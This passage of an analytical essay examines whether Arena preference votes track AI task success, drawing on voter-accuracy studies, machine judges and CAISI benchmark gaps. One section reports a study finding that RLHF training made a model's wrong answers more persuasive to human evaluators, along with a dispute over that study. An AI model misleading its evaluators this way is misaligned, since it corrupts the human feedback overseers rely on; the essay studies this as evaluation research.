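The most worrying possibility is that nearly all voters miss the same differences because the models have become better than the voters. Goedecke argues in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?* that this happened at around the level of GPT-4. People could see that GPT-4 was stronger than GPT-3.5 because it solved harder problems and got confused less often. Beyond that level, readers can't tell whether a puzzling answer is brilliant or nonsense.

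In an example Goedecke gives from Arena, two models were asked about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British India and gave long answers that broadly agreed but stressed different motives. One emphasised creating a class of Indian landowners to secure British control of the countryside, and the other emphasised the wish to keep Indians from gaining influence over the administration. Goedecke did not know which answer was better. An expert on the period might have known, or might have found them equally good, so the example fits a hidden difference as well as it fits a close contest.

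Goedecke's later post *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good* compares the problem to judging chess programs. Without an objective measure of chess ability, someone who loses to programs from the early 1980s would see no progress since then. Similarly, if language models kept improving steadily, users would notice rapid gains until the models matched their own ability, and then progress would seem to stop. Goedecke also recalls that GPT-5 was poorly received at launch, but after three months seemed very strong at long tasks that involve using tools.

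In the working equation, this means discrimination falls as models get stronger, as in the earlier example of four equally spaced models. Ratings would bunch at the top, and a test for intransitivity might not detect the lower discrimination.

One reply is that choosing the better of two answers can be easier than producing either. A person who can't write a program can often run two of them and see which one works. The chess comparison also supports this reply, since a weak player who can't tell which of two programs chose the better move can easily see which won the game. The reply is much less convincing for prompts like the one about Cornwallis, where the voter has no comparable result to observe.

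Goedecke's own solution, which relies on a similar advantage, is to give a new model a problem you are already working on, because you then understand the problem well enough to judge the answer. Many of Arena's voters may be in that position when they ask about their own work, but few will spend as long judging the answers.

A second reply is that voters did not get worse at telling models apart, since the stronger model's share of decisive votes on unchanged pairs held steady from January to August 2024. This rules out a general decline in attention over those months, but it doesn't answer Goedecke's claim that newer models are harder to judge. Voters could struggle to compare two models from 2026 even if they compare two from 2023 as well as they ever did.

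### Evidence on recent models

Much of the evidence on these questions is old. Liu and colleagues' votes and Lee's Arena votes date from 2023, and Chen and colleagues' votes end in August 2024. The newer votes that Bakshi and colleagues used are from April to July 2025. Lee's rule and Xing's proofs apply to models of any strength, but they don't measure how much today's voters miss.

*What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026), a talk by a member of Arena's staff, covers votes up to early 2026. The ratings of each developer's best model had kept rising since GPT-4 appeared on the site in 2023. Voters thus kept preferring newer models long after Goedecke expected them to lose track of improvements, which is evidence against a complete plateau. A partial plateau is still possible, with voters noticing a smaller share of each successive improvement. Gostev points out that relative preferences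 have no fixed ceiling, unlike a benchmark on which models can answer every question. Even so, the ratings can still understate the differences between the best models.

The forum post *what is lmarena actually measuring* suggests, as one of several hypotheses, that as questions get harder, the most persuasive answer may no longer be the correct one. Ratings would then rise faster than ability, and the rating gaps between newer and older models could be larger than their differences in ability.

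Gostev also reports how often voters rejected both answers in battles between the top 25 models. The rate was 17% to 20% until models began to reason at length before answering, about 12% after OpenAI released o1, its first such model, and about 9% in the latest period. Either the answers improved or their flaws became harder to notice.

The differences between subjects give some support to the first explanation. Dissatisfaction fell sharply in mathematics, where a voter can often check the result, and less in medicine, finance and law. If voters had stopped noticing flaws, the largest fall should have come in subjects where answers are harder to check. This evidence is only suggestive, though, because the prompts and the voters' expectations also changed over the period.

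Voters rejected both answers to difficult prompts from people with software expertise 23.5% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and 13% in the first quarter of 2026, so these voters still find fault with strong models. Arena recommends its expert prompts for telling leading models apart. Wider gaps between models on those prompts could mean that experts notice more, or that harder questions create larger real differences between the answers. Experts and other voters would have to judge the same pairs of answers to show which explanation is right.

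## Checking votes against known answers, and collecting better ones

Researchers can measure people's accuracy by showing them one right answer and one wrong one and recording the share who pick the right one. They can then use that accuracy to estimate discrimination, which they cannot determine from votes alone.

### Building the test

The pairs should come from the models being rated, because some models' mistakes are harder to spot than others'. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) shows a good way to collect the material. It took 600 programs that seven models, including Claude Opus, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 mini, had written for standard coding problems, and ran each program against the problem's full set of tests. The errors arose naturally, and nobody had to judge whether a program worked by reading it.

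Researchers could turn such results into a test for voters by pairing two models' answers to the same problem and keeping the pairs in which exactly one answer works. Each model should be right in half of the pairs and appear equally often on each side of the screen. Mixing the pairs with ordinary battles keeps voters from treating them differently. If voters judge 400 pairs, each once, and are right 80% of the time, the standard error of that accuracy is two percentage points.

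Asking a model to write wrong answers is easier, but the labels are less reliable. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined 20 suspicious pairs from the factuality part of RewardBench 2, where GPT-4o had been told to write wrong answers containing subtle errors. About half the pairs were mislabeled, because the supposedly right answer was a vague refusal, contained made-up facts or didn't follow the requested format. These pairs already looked doubtful, so the error rate in the whole set must be much lower. But even a few bad labels make a strong judge look worse. If 5% of labels are reversed, a judge that is right 95% of the time scores 90.5%, and its apparent odds of choosing correctly fall from 19 to 9.5.

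### From accuracy to discrimination

Suppose A's true lead over B is d in log-odds. Among pairs with exactly one correct answer, A then gave that answer in a share w = e^d/(1 + e^d). If a judge finds the correct answer with probability α, whichever model wrote it, then

A's share of the votes = wα + (1 − w)(1 − α)

When the models are close, w is about 1/2 + d/4 and the log-odds of A's share are about (2α − 1)d, so discrimination in the working equation is about 2α − 1. Larger gaps shrink more because the odds can't exceed α/(1 − α), as with the earlier judge who was right 75% of the time.

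The table applies this to three of the 21 machine judges in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026). The paper tested them on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs labelled for correctness.

| Judge | Accuracy | Discrimination for close models | True gap of 100 points | True gap of 400 points | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 0.93 | 92 | 346 | 571 |
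| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 0.62 | 61 | 196 | 254 |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 0.33 | 33 | 97 | 121 |

A single accuracy figure is not enough if voters miss one model's mistakes more often than the other's. Suppose voters are right 85% of the time when A has the correct answer but only 60% of the time when B has it. These accuracies are 1.73 and 0.41 in log-odds, and half the difference, 0.66, acts as a style term of 115 Elo points in A's favour. If the two models were equally able, A would still win 62.5% of these votes, which is a lead of 89 Elo points.

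Machine judges show such differences. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models check answers to questions about medical images, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers from every source. On average, the judges favoured their own answers over other models' more strongly when the answers were wrong than when they were right.

The test should also include pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong, because real voters often pick a winner in those cases too. If they pick at random, and a share c of decisive votes is on pairs with exactly one correct answer, discrimination for close models falls to c(2α − 1). If that share were half, voters with an accuracy of 80% would show 30% of the true gap.

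### Wrong answers that won votes

The best-known examples of wrong answers winning on Arena come from Surge AI, a company that sells human labelling and so has an interest in discrediting volunteers' votes. In one, the winning answer placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* at Dorothy's first sight of the Emerald City instead of her arrival in Oz. In another, the winner claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area.

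Two examples show that wrong answers sometimes win, but not how often. Surge AI also reports disagreeing with 52% of 500 Arena votes, but does not describe how it chose or judged them. Picking winners by coin toss would produce about 50% disagreement on decisive votes, so the figure would mean that the votes contained no information about quality as Surge AI sees it. Reviews that describe their methods found much better agreement on other voting sites.

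Three researchers from *SciArena* each reviewed 50 randomly chosen votes from the site's users. Of the 133 votes in their results, they considered 98 clearly reasonable, 23 acceptable but open to dispute, and 12 wrong. They may have been more lenient than people voting independently, because they were reviewing votes already cast on their own site.

In *Search Arena* (2025), which covers models that search the web, three experts judged 100 samples and agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties. If every pair had one right answer and the experts always found it, the users would be right 68% of the time. If experts and users were instead equally accurate and made independent mistakes, both would be right 80% of the time. Discrimination for close models would be 0.36 in the first case and 0.60 in the second. But many of the prompts have no single right answer, so some of the disagreement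 must come from differences in taste.

A small fact-check in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) shows that correctness rarely comes up in ordinary chat. Most of the 50 conversations were about recommendations, feelings or opinions. Twelve responses made factual claims, nine of these contained at least one error, and two users chose the option with the most errors. One user, an expert on Italian comics, knew enough to catch the model inventing facts. Another regarded accurate replies about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda, and reading them more carefully would not have changed that view.

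Voters at least seem to read the answers. When *RSI Arena* mixed in battles where one answer was off-topic, voters passed 261 of the 269 checks. But an off-topic answer is far easier to spot than a wrong date, so we can't infer much from this about their accuracy on plausible mistakes. There still seems to be no systematic audit of Arena's own votes with enough known answers to estimate accuracy.

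### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

The most detailed evidence of people missing mistakes comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Evaluators checked answers a model gave before and after it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people would approve. In a reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, after seeing the model's choice and its argument. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

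| Task | Training signal | Error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Imitation of Arena votes | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Reading | Imitation of evaluators on this task | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved correctness. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. But the trained model's wrong programs were often harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test.

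The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. If a voter approved programs at those rates and voted whenever exactly one of two seemed right, they would prefer the trained version's program by 2.2 to 1, a lead of 136 Elo points, although neither program works.

The models were small, early ones, and later work has cast doubt on the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code had cut the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to 482 tokens, so most questions were impossible to answer. The network that scored the answers during training did not see the passage at all. When they repeated the training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time.

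Their longer account on the forum LessWrong describes a new run with the full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, in which the model's accuracy rose along with its reward. They reran only the reading task with the Arena-based signal, and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the code had shortened about 30% of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect there. Wen and colleagues replied that many companies shorten inputs this way, and that withholding the passage imitates people who have no time to read it.

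This dispute is about whether ordinary training produces such models. The human measurement matters more for ratings, and nobody has overturned it. People approved one model's wrong answers far more often than another's, and a preference rating would count that difference in the first model's favor.

### Machine judges on checkable answers

Norman and colleagues tested their judges on both human preferences and correctness, and the results differed widely. On MT-Bench, where the labels are experts' preferences, GPT-4o agreed with people 83.2% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.9%. On JudgeBench, which tests correctness, their accuracies were 66.7% and 96.4%. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench by chance-corrected agreement, but twentieth on JudgeBench. A developer who picks a judge because it agrees with human votes may therefore get one that is poor at detecting errors.

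The best judges in that study date from February 2026, and newer models probably do better. But accuracy on one set of questions doesn't carry over to harder ones. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, seven judges voted on whether programs worked, and the majority was right 82.2% of the time. On the 98 programs where the vote was closest, it was right only 65.3% of the time.

More judges add little if they make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different companies. Six such judges were equivalent to about two independent ones, and adding more with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.4. Adding five open-weight models, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models, raised it to between three and four.

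### Harder prompts

Harder prompts can widen a rating gap simply because they produce more pairs with exactly one correct answer. Two models with a true gap of 174 points, or 1 in log-odds, might answer 95% and 87% of easy prompts correctly, and 62% and 38% of hard ones. Suppose voters always choose a winner, are right 80% of the time when exactly one answer is correct, and guess otherwise. The models would then be rated 16 points apart on the easy prompts and 51 points apart on the hard ones.

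That gain depends on voters being as accurate on hard prompts as on easy ones. If their accuracy fell from 80% to 60% on hard prompts, those prompts would give a gap of 17 points, hardly more than the easy prompts give.

Accuracy is likely to drop, at least for machines. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) used a model to check proposed solutions to problems from three benchmarks, GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH-500 (competition problems) and JEEBench (an Indian engineering entrance exam). The model approved at most 5.2% of wrong solutions on any benchmark, but the share of correct solutions it approved fell from 86.7% on GSM8K to 60.8% on MATH-500 and 25.0% on JEEBench. The cause is unclear. Longer solutions offer more to object to, but length did not account for the fall.

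Suppose this model compared a right and a wrong solution by checking each separately, and named a winner only when it approved exactly one. If it approved 5.2% of wrong solutions, it would name a winner in 83% of pairs from GSM8K and be right in 99% of those. On JEEBench it would name a winner in only 28% of pairs and be right in 86% of those. So on hard questions, a judge that can call a tie mostly names fewer winners, while one that must always choose would lose more accuracy.

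People still vote for the response they prefer when the prompts are harder, so their votes still measure preference. The votes come closer to measuring task success only where correctness decides more of them.

### Expert voters

Experts should notice more than other voters, but few studies compare the two on the same answers. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected over 6,000 votes from 105 computer scientists on research proposals written by language models. Each pair went to someone who knew the field. The experts saw the same titles and abstracts as the models and voted on overall quality, novelty, feasibility, significance and specificity.

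When more than one expert judged the same pair, they agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was as high as 0.61, probably because it counts it as partial agreement when one expert calls a tie and another picks a winner. The 56.8% isn't comparable with the 68% in Search Arena, which excludes ties. Since no ordinary voters judged these proposals, the study doesn't show how much using experts improved the judgments.

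Machine judges could not replace the experts. Counting ties as half right, the best judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, matched the experts' votes on overall quality 72.6% of the time, compared with 50.6% for guessing. On feasibility, it matched them 64.6% of the time, and most of the other 13 judges scored below 60%. A fluent proposal can mislead a judge when its method has a hidden flaw.

*Ideation Arena* measures preference, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which would work. Its ratings also count ties and "both are bad" votes as half a win for each model, which shrinks the gaps between models. An Elo gap therefore doesn't measure how much more likely one model is than another to produce successful research.

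If experts had an accuracy of 80% and other voters 68%, discrimination for close models would be 0.60 with expert votes and 0.36 with the others. The number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of discrimination, so each expert vote would be worth nearly three other votes. A site could test whether this gap in accuracy is realistic by giving both groups the same pairs with known answers.

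### Running the code and taking longer

When comparing programs, a voter can look at what the code does instead of reading it. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a voting site that runs both models' programs and lets the visitor click through the resulting web page, game or diagram, edit the code and run it again. The site shows both results together, so a faster model gains no advantage. The paper's ratings use 4,731 votes from conversations with at least two exchanges in which the code had run.

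Zhuo and colleagues found that most machine judges predicted human preferences better when they saw the results of running the code. The researchers did not collect people's votes on the same programs before and after running them, so we don't know how much running the code helps human judges.

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators could also run the programs, but still misjudged 31.3% of them before the RLHF training and 45.7% after it. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark averaged 34. Running the code reveals only the errors that the voter's own tests trigger. It probably helps most with web pages and games, where failures are visible at once.

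Such votes measure task success only if the voter applies a fixed standard, such as running the full set of tests and picking the program that passes, and then the vote is no longer needed. Without a fixed standard, people also reward good design and readable code, as they may well want to.

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) show that formal checks miss part of such judgments. They tried to predict real decisions, such as which code changes a project's maintainers accepted and which answers won votes on a mathematics site. Automatic checks and written criteria together fell short of a model trained directly on the decisions, by 8% to 28% across the software tasks and 8% to 26% across the mathematical ones. So even voters who notice everything would not necessarily rank models by how often they pass tests.

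There is less evidence on whether longer use helps. BigCodeArena requires two exchanges before a vote, but the published ratings have no comparison group that voted after one. Extra time did not protect Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who spent an average of 558 seconds on each program from the trained model and 540 on each from the original. A useful experiment would randomly assign people to vote at once or after a day of working with the answer, on tasks whose results researchers can check later. Votes cast after longer use would still measure preference, but by then the voters may have discovered whether the answer worked.

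### Judging a criticism instead of an answer

A person who can't check a long proof may still be able to check one alleged mistake in it. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds a mathematics benchmark on this difference. One model writes a question and its own answer, and the question stays in the benchmark only if the answer survives criticism from all the other models. Those models then answer the question, and the model that wrote it either accepts each answer or points to a specific error, for example by giving a counterexample or identifying a step that doesn't follow.

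A panel of models rules on each criticism. If the panel isn't unanimous, people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science decide. Eight models wrote 352 questions and gave 2,464 answers. The human decisions took about 90 hours.

Marro and colleagues then fit a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which models compete against questions:

log-odds that an answer survives = answering model's strength − question's difficulty

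This has the same form as the Rasch model, so the gap between two language models is the difference in their log-odds of giving an answer that survives criticism. The design is therefore much closer to a test of task success than to a preference rating, though a wrong answer still counts as correct if its critic misses the error, and a correct one can lose if it leaves out so many steps that nobody can check it.

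The approach makes judging easier. With GPT-5.4 as the reference, the models' criticisms were sound in 88% to 96% of cases, although the share of questions they answered correctly ranged from 16% to 99%. The correlation with the original ranking was at least 0.98 whichever model replaced the human adjudicators, even GPT-3.5, which was by far the weakest at answering. This is the best evidence that a judge can be weaker than the models it grades, but eight models that range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 are easy to rank. A judge could get that order right and still misjudge the gaps among the top four.

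The scores correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with results on three mathematics competitions, again for only eight models. The fitting method pulls the scores towards zero, and the published "Elo" values are a rescaled version of them, so a 400-point gap need not mean odds of ten to one, and anyone using the gaps should check their unit.

### Comparing answers that are all correct

Two models that solve every task in a benchmark have the same success rate, but how they solve the tasks may still distinguish them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether a machine judge can use such differences. The study took science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity tasks that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved. The judge compared pairs of correct solutions, including the models' reasoning and tool use. The researchers used seven or eight earlier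 models of known ability to convert its verdicts into a prediction of how well a new model would do on harder tasks.

When the judge compared pairs of solutions, the mean squared error for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026 was 0.26. Assuming that every new model equalled the average earlier one gave an error of 1.37. If the ability scale is in natural log-odds, as in the Rasch model, these correspond to typical errors of about 89 and 203 Elo points. When the judge scored each solution on its own, the mean squared error was 1.01. The improvement from comparing pairs was clearest in coding and cybersecurity, and was not statistically significant in science or mathematics taken separately.

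The judge's verdicts are preferences between two correct answers, but the conversion turns them into a forecast of task success. They also show that votes between two correct answers need not be random. If voters also tend to favour the more capable model on such pairs, c(2α − 1) underestimates their discrimination. However, Arena's voters see less than this judge did, and hiding the reasoning raised the error on coding from 0.18 to 0.62.

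The conversion from votes to ability can fail when a new kind of model appears. In early 2025, judges calibrated on late-2024 models underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units, roughly 360 to 520 Elo points on the same assumption. Their predictions for ordinary models of the same period were about as accurate as usual. Removing the reasoning from the solutions only halved the squared error, so the reasoning's unfamiliar length and form can't explain all of the error. A conversion that works for one generation of models could therefore greatly understate the next generation's lead.

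## Comparing preference gaps with task-success gaps for the same models

Tests with known answers can measure task-success gaps, which votes alone can't. On 1 May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published such gaps in an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI rated four models that Arena also rates, in the same unit Arena uses.

### Four models on two scales

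CAISI fitted the Rasch model described earlier to results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. The benchmarks cover cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI gave each domain equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. A model with a 200-point lead over another has about three times the odds of solving a given task.

The scores, with 95% intervals, were 1260 ± 28 for GPT-5.5, 999 ± 27 for Claude Opus 4.6, 800 ± 28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 749 ± 46 for GPT-5.4 mini. If the Rasch model holds, decisive votes from a perfect checker would produce the same gaps between models for any mix of tasks.

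The fairest comparison uses ratings that leave out ties, which Arena publishes alongside its main leaderboard. The next table uses these ratings from November 2026, with entries matched to models by developer, price and rank. Opus 4.6 is rated 1522 and GPT-5.4 mini 1449. DeepSeek V4 Pro has two April versions, rated 1457 and 1462, and GPT-5.5 is probably one of three OpenAI entries rated between 1484 and 1492. These ratings have margins of four to six points.

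| Pair | CAISI gap | Odds | Arena gap | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 over DeepSeek V4 Pro | 460 ± 40 | 14 | 22 to 35 | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| GPT-5.5 over GPT-5.4 mini | 511 ± 54 | 19 | 35 to 43 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| GPT-5.5 over Opus 4.6 | 261 ± 39 | 4.5 | −38 to −30 | 0.8 |
| Opus 4.6 over DeepSeek V4 Pro | 199 ± 39 | 3.1 | 60 to 65 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| Opus 4.6 over GPT-5.4 mini | 250 ± 53 | 4.2 | 73 | 1.5 |
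| DeepSeek V4 Pro over GPT-5.4 mini | 51 ± 54 | 1.3 | 8 to 13 | 1.0 to 1.1 |

CAISI estimates that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's. Arena voters prefer GPT-5.5 to DeepSeek V4 Pro by about 1.2 to 1 at most. They also prefer Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 scores well above Opus 4.6 on CAISI's tests. The margins of error on CAISI's gaps assume that errors for different models are independent.

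The six-month difference in dates probably matters little, because Opus 4.6's rating on the main leaderboard hardly changed between spring and November. The reasoning settings also differ slightly, since CAISI ran each model at its highest level, while most of Arena's entries use "high".

### Ties, style and easy prompts

Counting ties as half a win compresses Arena's main ratings, but not nearly enough to explain the mismatch. On 18 November 2026, Arena's main leaderboard put Opus 4.6 at 1503, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1458 and the small IBM model Granite 4.1 8B at 1305. Leaving out ties widens Opus 4.6's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro from 45 points to between 60 and 65, and over Granite from 198 to 270. Both gaps grow by roughly a third, so multiplying a gap on the main leaderboard by about 1.36 gives an estimate of the gap in decisive votes.

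Length and formatting can't explain the mismatch either, because Arena's default ratings already control for them. Differences in tone or manner that the regression doesn't measure could still affect the ratings.

If easy prompts were hiding the differences between models, the gaps should widen on harder ones. *Introducing Hard Prompts*, by Li, Chiang and Dunlap, describes how Arena selects hard prompts by criteria such as domain knowledge, complexity and problem-solving. In their 2024 results, the small model Llama 3 8B matched an early GPT-4 on English prompts in general but fell well behind it on hard ones.

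The next table shows how far Opus 4.6 led five other models on 22 November 2026 on Arena's main leaderboard and in its ratings for hard prompts and mathematics. All of these ratings count ties.

| Lead of Opus 4.6 over | All prompts | Hard prompts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 27 | 29 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45 | 50 | – |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 55 | 58 | 56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67 | 71 | 92 |
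| Granite 4.1 8B | 198 | 210 | 199 |

Every gap is wider on hard prompts, but only by 2 to 12 points. Hard prompts account for 48% of all votes, so they also influence the main leaderboard. After adjusting for that overlap, gaps on hard prompts are about 14% wider than on other prompts. In mathematics, where voters can often check the result, one gap is much wider and another much narrower. The fifteen leading models span 33 points in mathematics, 31 on hard prompts and 34 across all prompts, so all three separate the strongest models about equally well.

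Arena's coding scores can be compared with CAISI's evaluation from the same month. On 14 May 2026, Arena's list of the best coding models for their price put Claude Opus 4.7 first at 1563 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1500. The list includes a model only if it scores higher than every cheaper one. GPT-5.5 cost more than Opus 4.7 but was missing, so if Arena had its price, it scored no higher than 1563. In that case, GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro in coding by at most 63 points, or about 86 if ties are excluded. On CAISI's test of porting programs from one language to another, the gap between the same two models was 263 points.

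Easy prompts could still matter in a way these categories don't reveal, because a prompt can meet Arena's criteria for difficulty even if every leading model can handle it. Arena selects its expert prompts more strictly. They made up only 5.5% of all prompts when the site introduced them in November 2025, and Arena reported that they separate models more sharply. Ratings of these four models on expert prompts would be a better test.

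### Different tasks

The gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro varies greatly by benchmark. The table converts CAISI's success rates into Elo points, mostly using the more precise figures in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Benchmark | Kind of task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive | Breaking into practice systems | 70.5% | 32% | 282 |
| PortBench | Porting programs | 78.0% | 43.8% | 263 |
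| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | 258 |
| SMT 2025 | School mathematics contest | 98.7% | 95.7% | 213 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 95.5% | 90.4% | 141 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported software bugs | 81.0% | 73.6% | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | 79.0% | 73.5% | 53 |
| PUMaC 2024 | School mathematics contest | 96.4% | 96.4% | 0 |

GPT-5.5 also solved every problem in OTIS-AIME 2025, a mock mathematics contest, while DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97.1%. A perfect score implies infinite odds of success, so this gap has no finite value. PortBench measures the share of hidden tests that a program passes, so its percentages are not exactly probabilities of completing a task. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's 32% on CTF-Archive from a subset of the tasks.

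The cybersecurity and porting tasks require a model to work as an agent with tools and a large token budget, which few Arena visitors ask for. FrontierScience is closer to a hard question in a chat. Its gap is 53 points, with a standard error of about 41, so Arena's gap of 22 to 35 points is within one standard error of it. The votes and the tests may therefore be consistent on questions of this kind.

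The choice of tests also affects how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the leaders. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, the model is about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old at the time. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performs like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI chose its suite before it saw the results and included private tests that DeepSeek could not have trained on. These precautions make CAISI's ranking more trustworthy, but they don't ensure that the suite represents what people ask on Arena.

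CAISI and Arena's visitors may also have had different access to GPT-5.5. In the July assessment, CAISI switched off the model's system-level safeguards to measure its full ability. If Arena's visitors used the public version, safeguards may have blocked some answers to security questions, which would reduce the model's votes without making it less capable.

A model's Arena rank can vary widely by task. In Arena's ratings of 22 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first in creative writing, eighth across all prompts, tenth in mathematics and fourteenth on hard prompts. A single rating averages over these differences, and CAISI's average gives a fifth of the weight to cybersecurity and another fifth to abstract puzzles.

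### How far to trust CAISI's gaps

The overall gap of 460 points is larger than every finite gap in the benchmark table. An average over the domains would be roughly 200 points. Some of this difference is expected, because overall success rates understate the gap when tasks vary in difficulty. On CTF-Archive, a 460-point lead would fit the results if task difficulty had a standard deviation of about two units of natural log-odds. But CAISI describes all 285 of these tasks as difficult, so their difficulty may not vary that much.

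The SWE-Bench Verified results are harder to reconcile with a lead that large. If all the tasks were equally difficult, a model with 14 times DeepSeek's odds would solve 98% of them, but GPT-5.5 solved 81%. Either GPT-5.5's advantage is smaller on this benchmark than elsewhere, or most of the tasks are trivial or nearly impossible for both models. If the advantage varies that much between benchmarks, the Rasch model's single capability score is only a rough summary of a model's ability.

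CAISI's later work supports the view that capability depends on the domain. Its July assessment placed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, level with GPT-5.2 overall. When CAISI fit the cybersecurity tests separately, GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6, which CAISI had rated well above GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro in its general evaluation.

Small changes in score also produce large changes in log-odds near the top of a benchmark. CAISI ran the mathematics tests for the July assessment with a special prompt from Z.ai, and reported that scores without it were 5% to 10% lower. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on SMT 2025. A score five percentage points lower, for the same model on the same problems, would reduce its log-odds by more than 200 Elo points.

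CAISI may also have multiplied natural log-odds by 400 instead of 174, which would inflate every gap by a factor of 2.3 and turn a true gap of 200 points into 460. The results are not evidence of this mistake, because a wide spread in task difficulty would produce much the same pattern, and CAISI states the correct unit in both documents. CAISI's results for individual tasks would show which explanation is right. Until those are checked, a cautious reader can treat the task-success gap as somewhere between 200 and 460 points. Even the lower figure is about six times the largest Arena gap that fits this pair.

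### What voters would have to miss

The three pairs without GPT-5.5 look like ordinary compression. If voters pick the correct answer 67% of the time when exactly one answer is correct, CAISI's gaps would shrink to 62 points between Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Arena's gap is 60 to 65), 74 between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini (Arena's is 73), and 17 between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini (Arena's is 8 to 13). The 67% rate is close to the 68% agreement between experts and users in Search Arena.

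The same voters should put GPT-5.5 about 76 points ahead of Opus 4.6, but it is at least 30 points behind. Voters missing differences in correctness can't alone explain this reversal, because voters who miss most of a difference still slightly favour the better model. Either the voters' tasks must differ from those used to measure task success, or votes must also depend on something other than correctness.

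Two explanations fit the four models reasonably well. The first assumes that voters are right 67% of the time and that GPT-5.5 has a disadvantage of about 90 points for some other reason, and it reproduces all six gaps to within about 20 points. The second assumes that voters are right 56% of the time and that Opus 4.6 has an advantage of about 50 points, and it reproduces every gap to within about seven points. The two explanations imply very different amounts of compression, but the second's better fit is weak evidence for it because only three of the gaps are independent and each explanation has two adjustable numbers.

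The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index has its own scale, so differences between scores are not measured in Elo points. Three models have almost the same score on the index but very different Arena ratings.

| Model | Epoch index | Arena rating without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.6 | 1485 |
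| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.7 | 1457 to 1462 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 1428 |

Opus 4.5 leads GPT-5 by 57 points on Arena, enough to win 58% of decisive votes, although the tests find no difference between them. This favours the explanation that Claude models have an advantage of about 50 points. It also fits the ratings without ties, where OpenAI's best entry was 23rd.

Claude's advantage may come from qualities that benchmarks don't test, such as tact, clarity or understanding vague requests, rather than from bias. Epoch's index is also imprecise. Its intervals are 147.3 to 156.3 for GPT-5 and 146.6 to 155.9 for Opus 4.5, so the two models may not be exactly equal. Still, if a 57-point preference lead doesn't show up in tests of task success, smaller leads between developers are not a reliable guide to it.

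GLM-5.2 scored below GPT-5.5 on all nine benchmarks in CAISI's July assessment, including PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. But the two models are about level in Arena's ratings without ties, where GLM-5.2 is one of two Z.ai entries rated 1484 and 1491.

### Arena's top score over time

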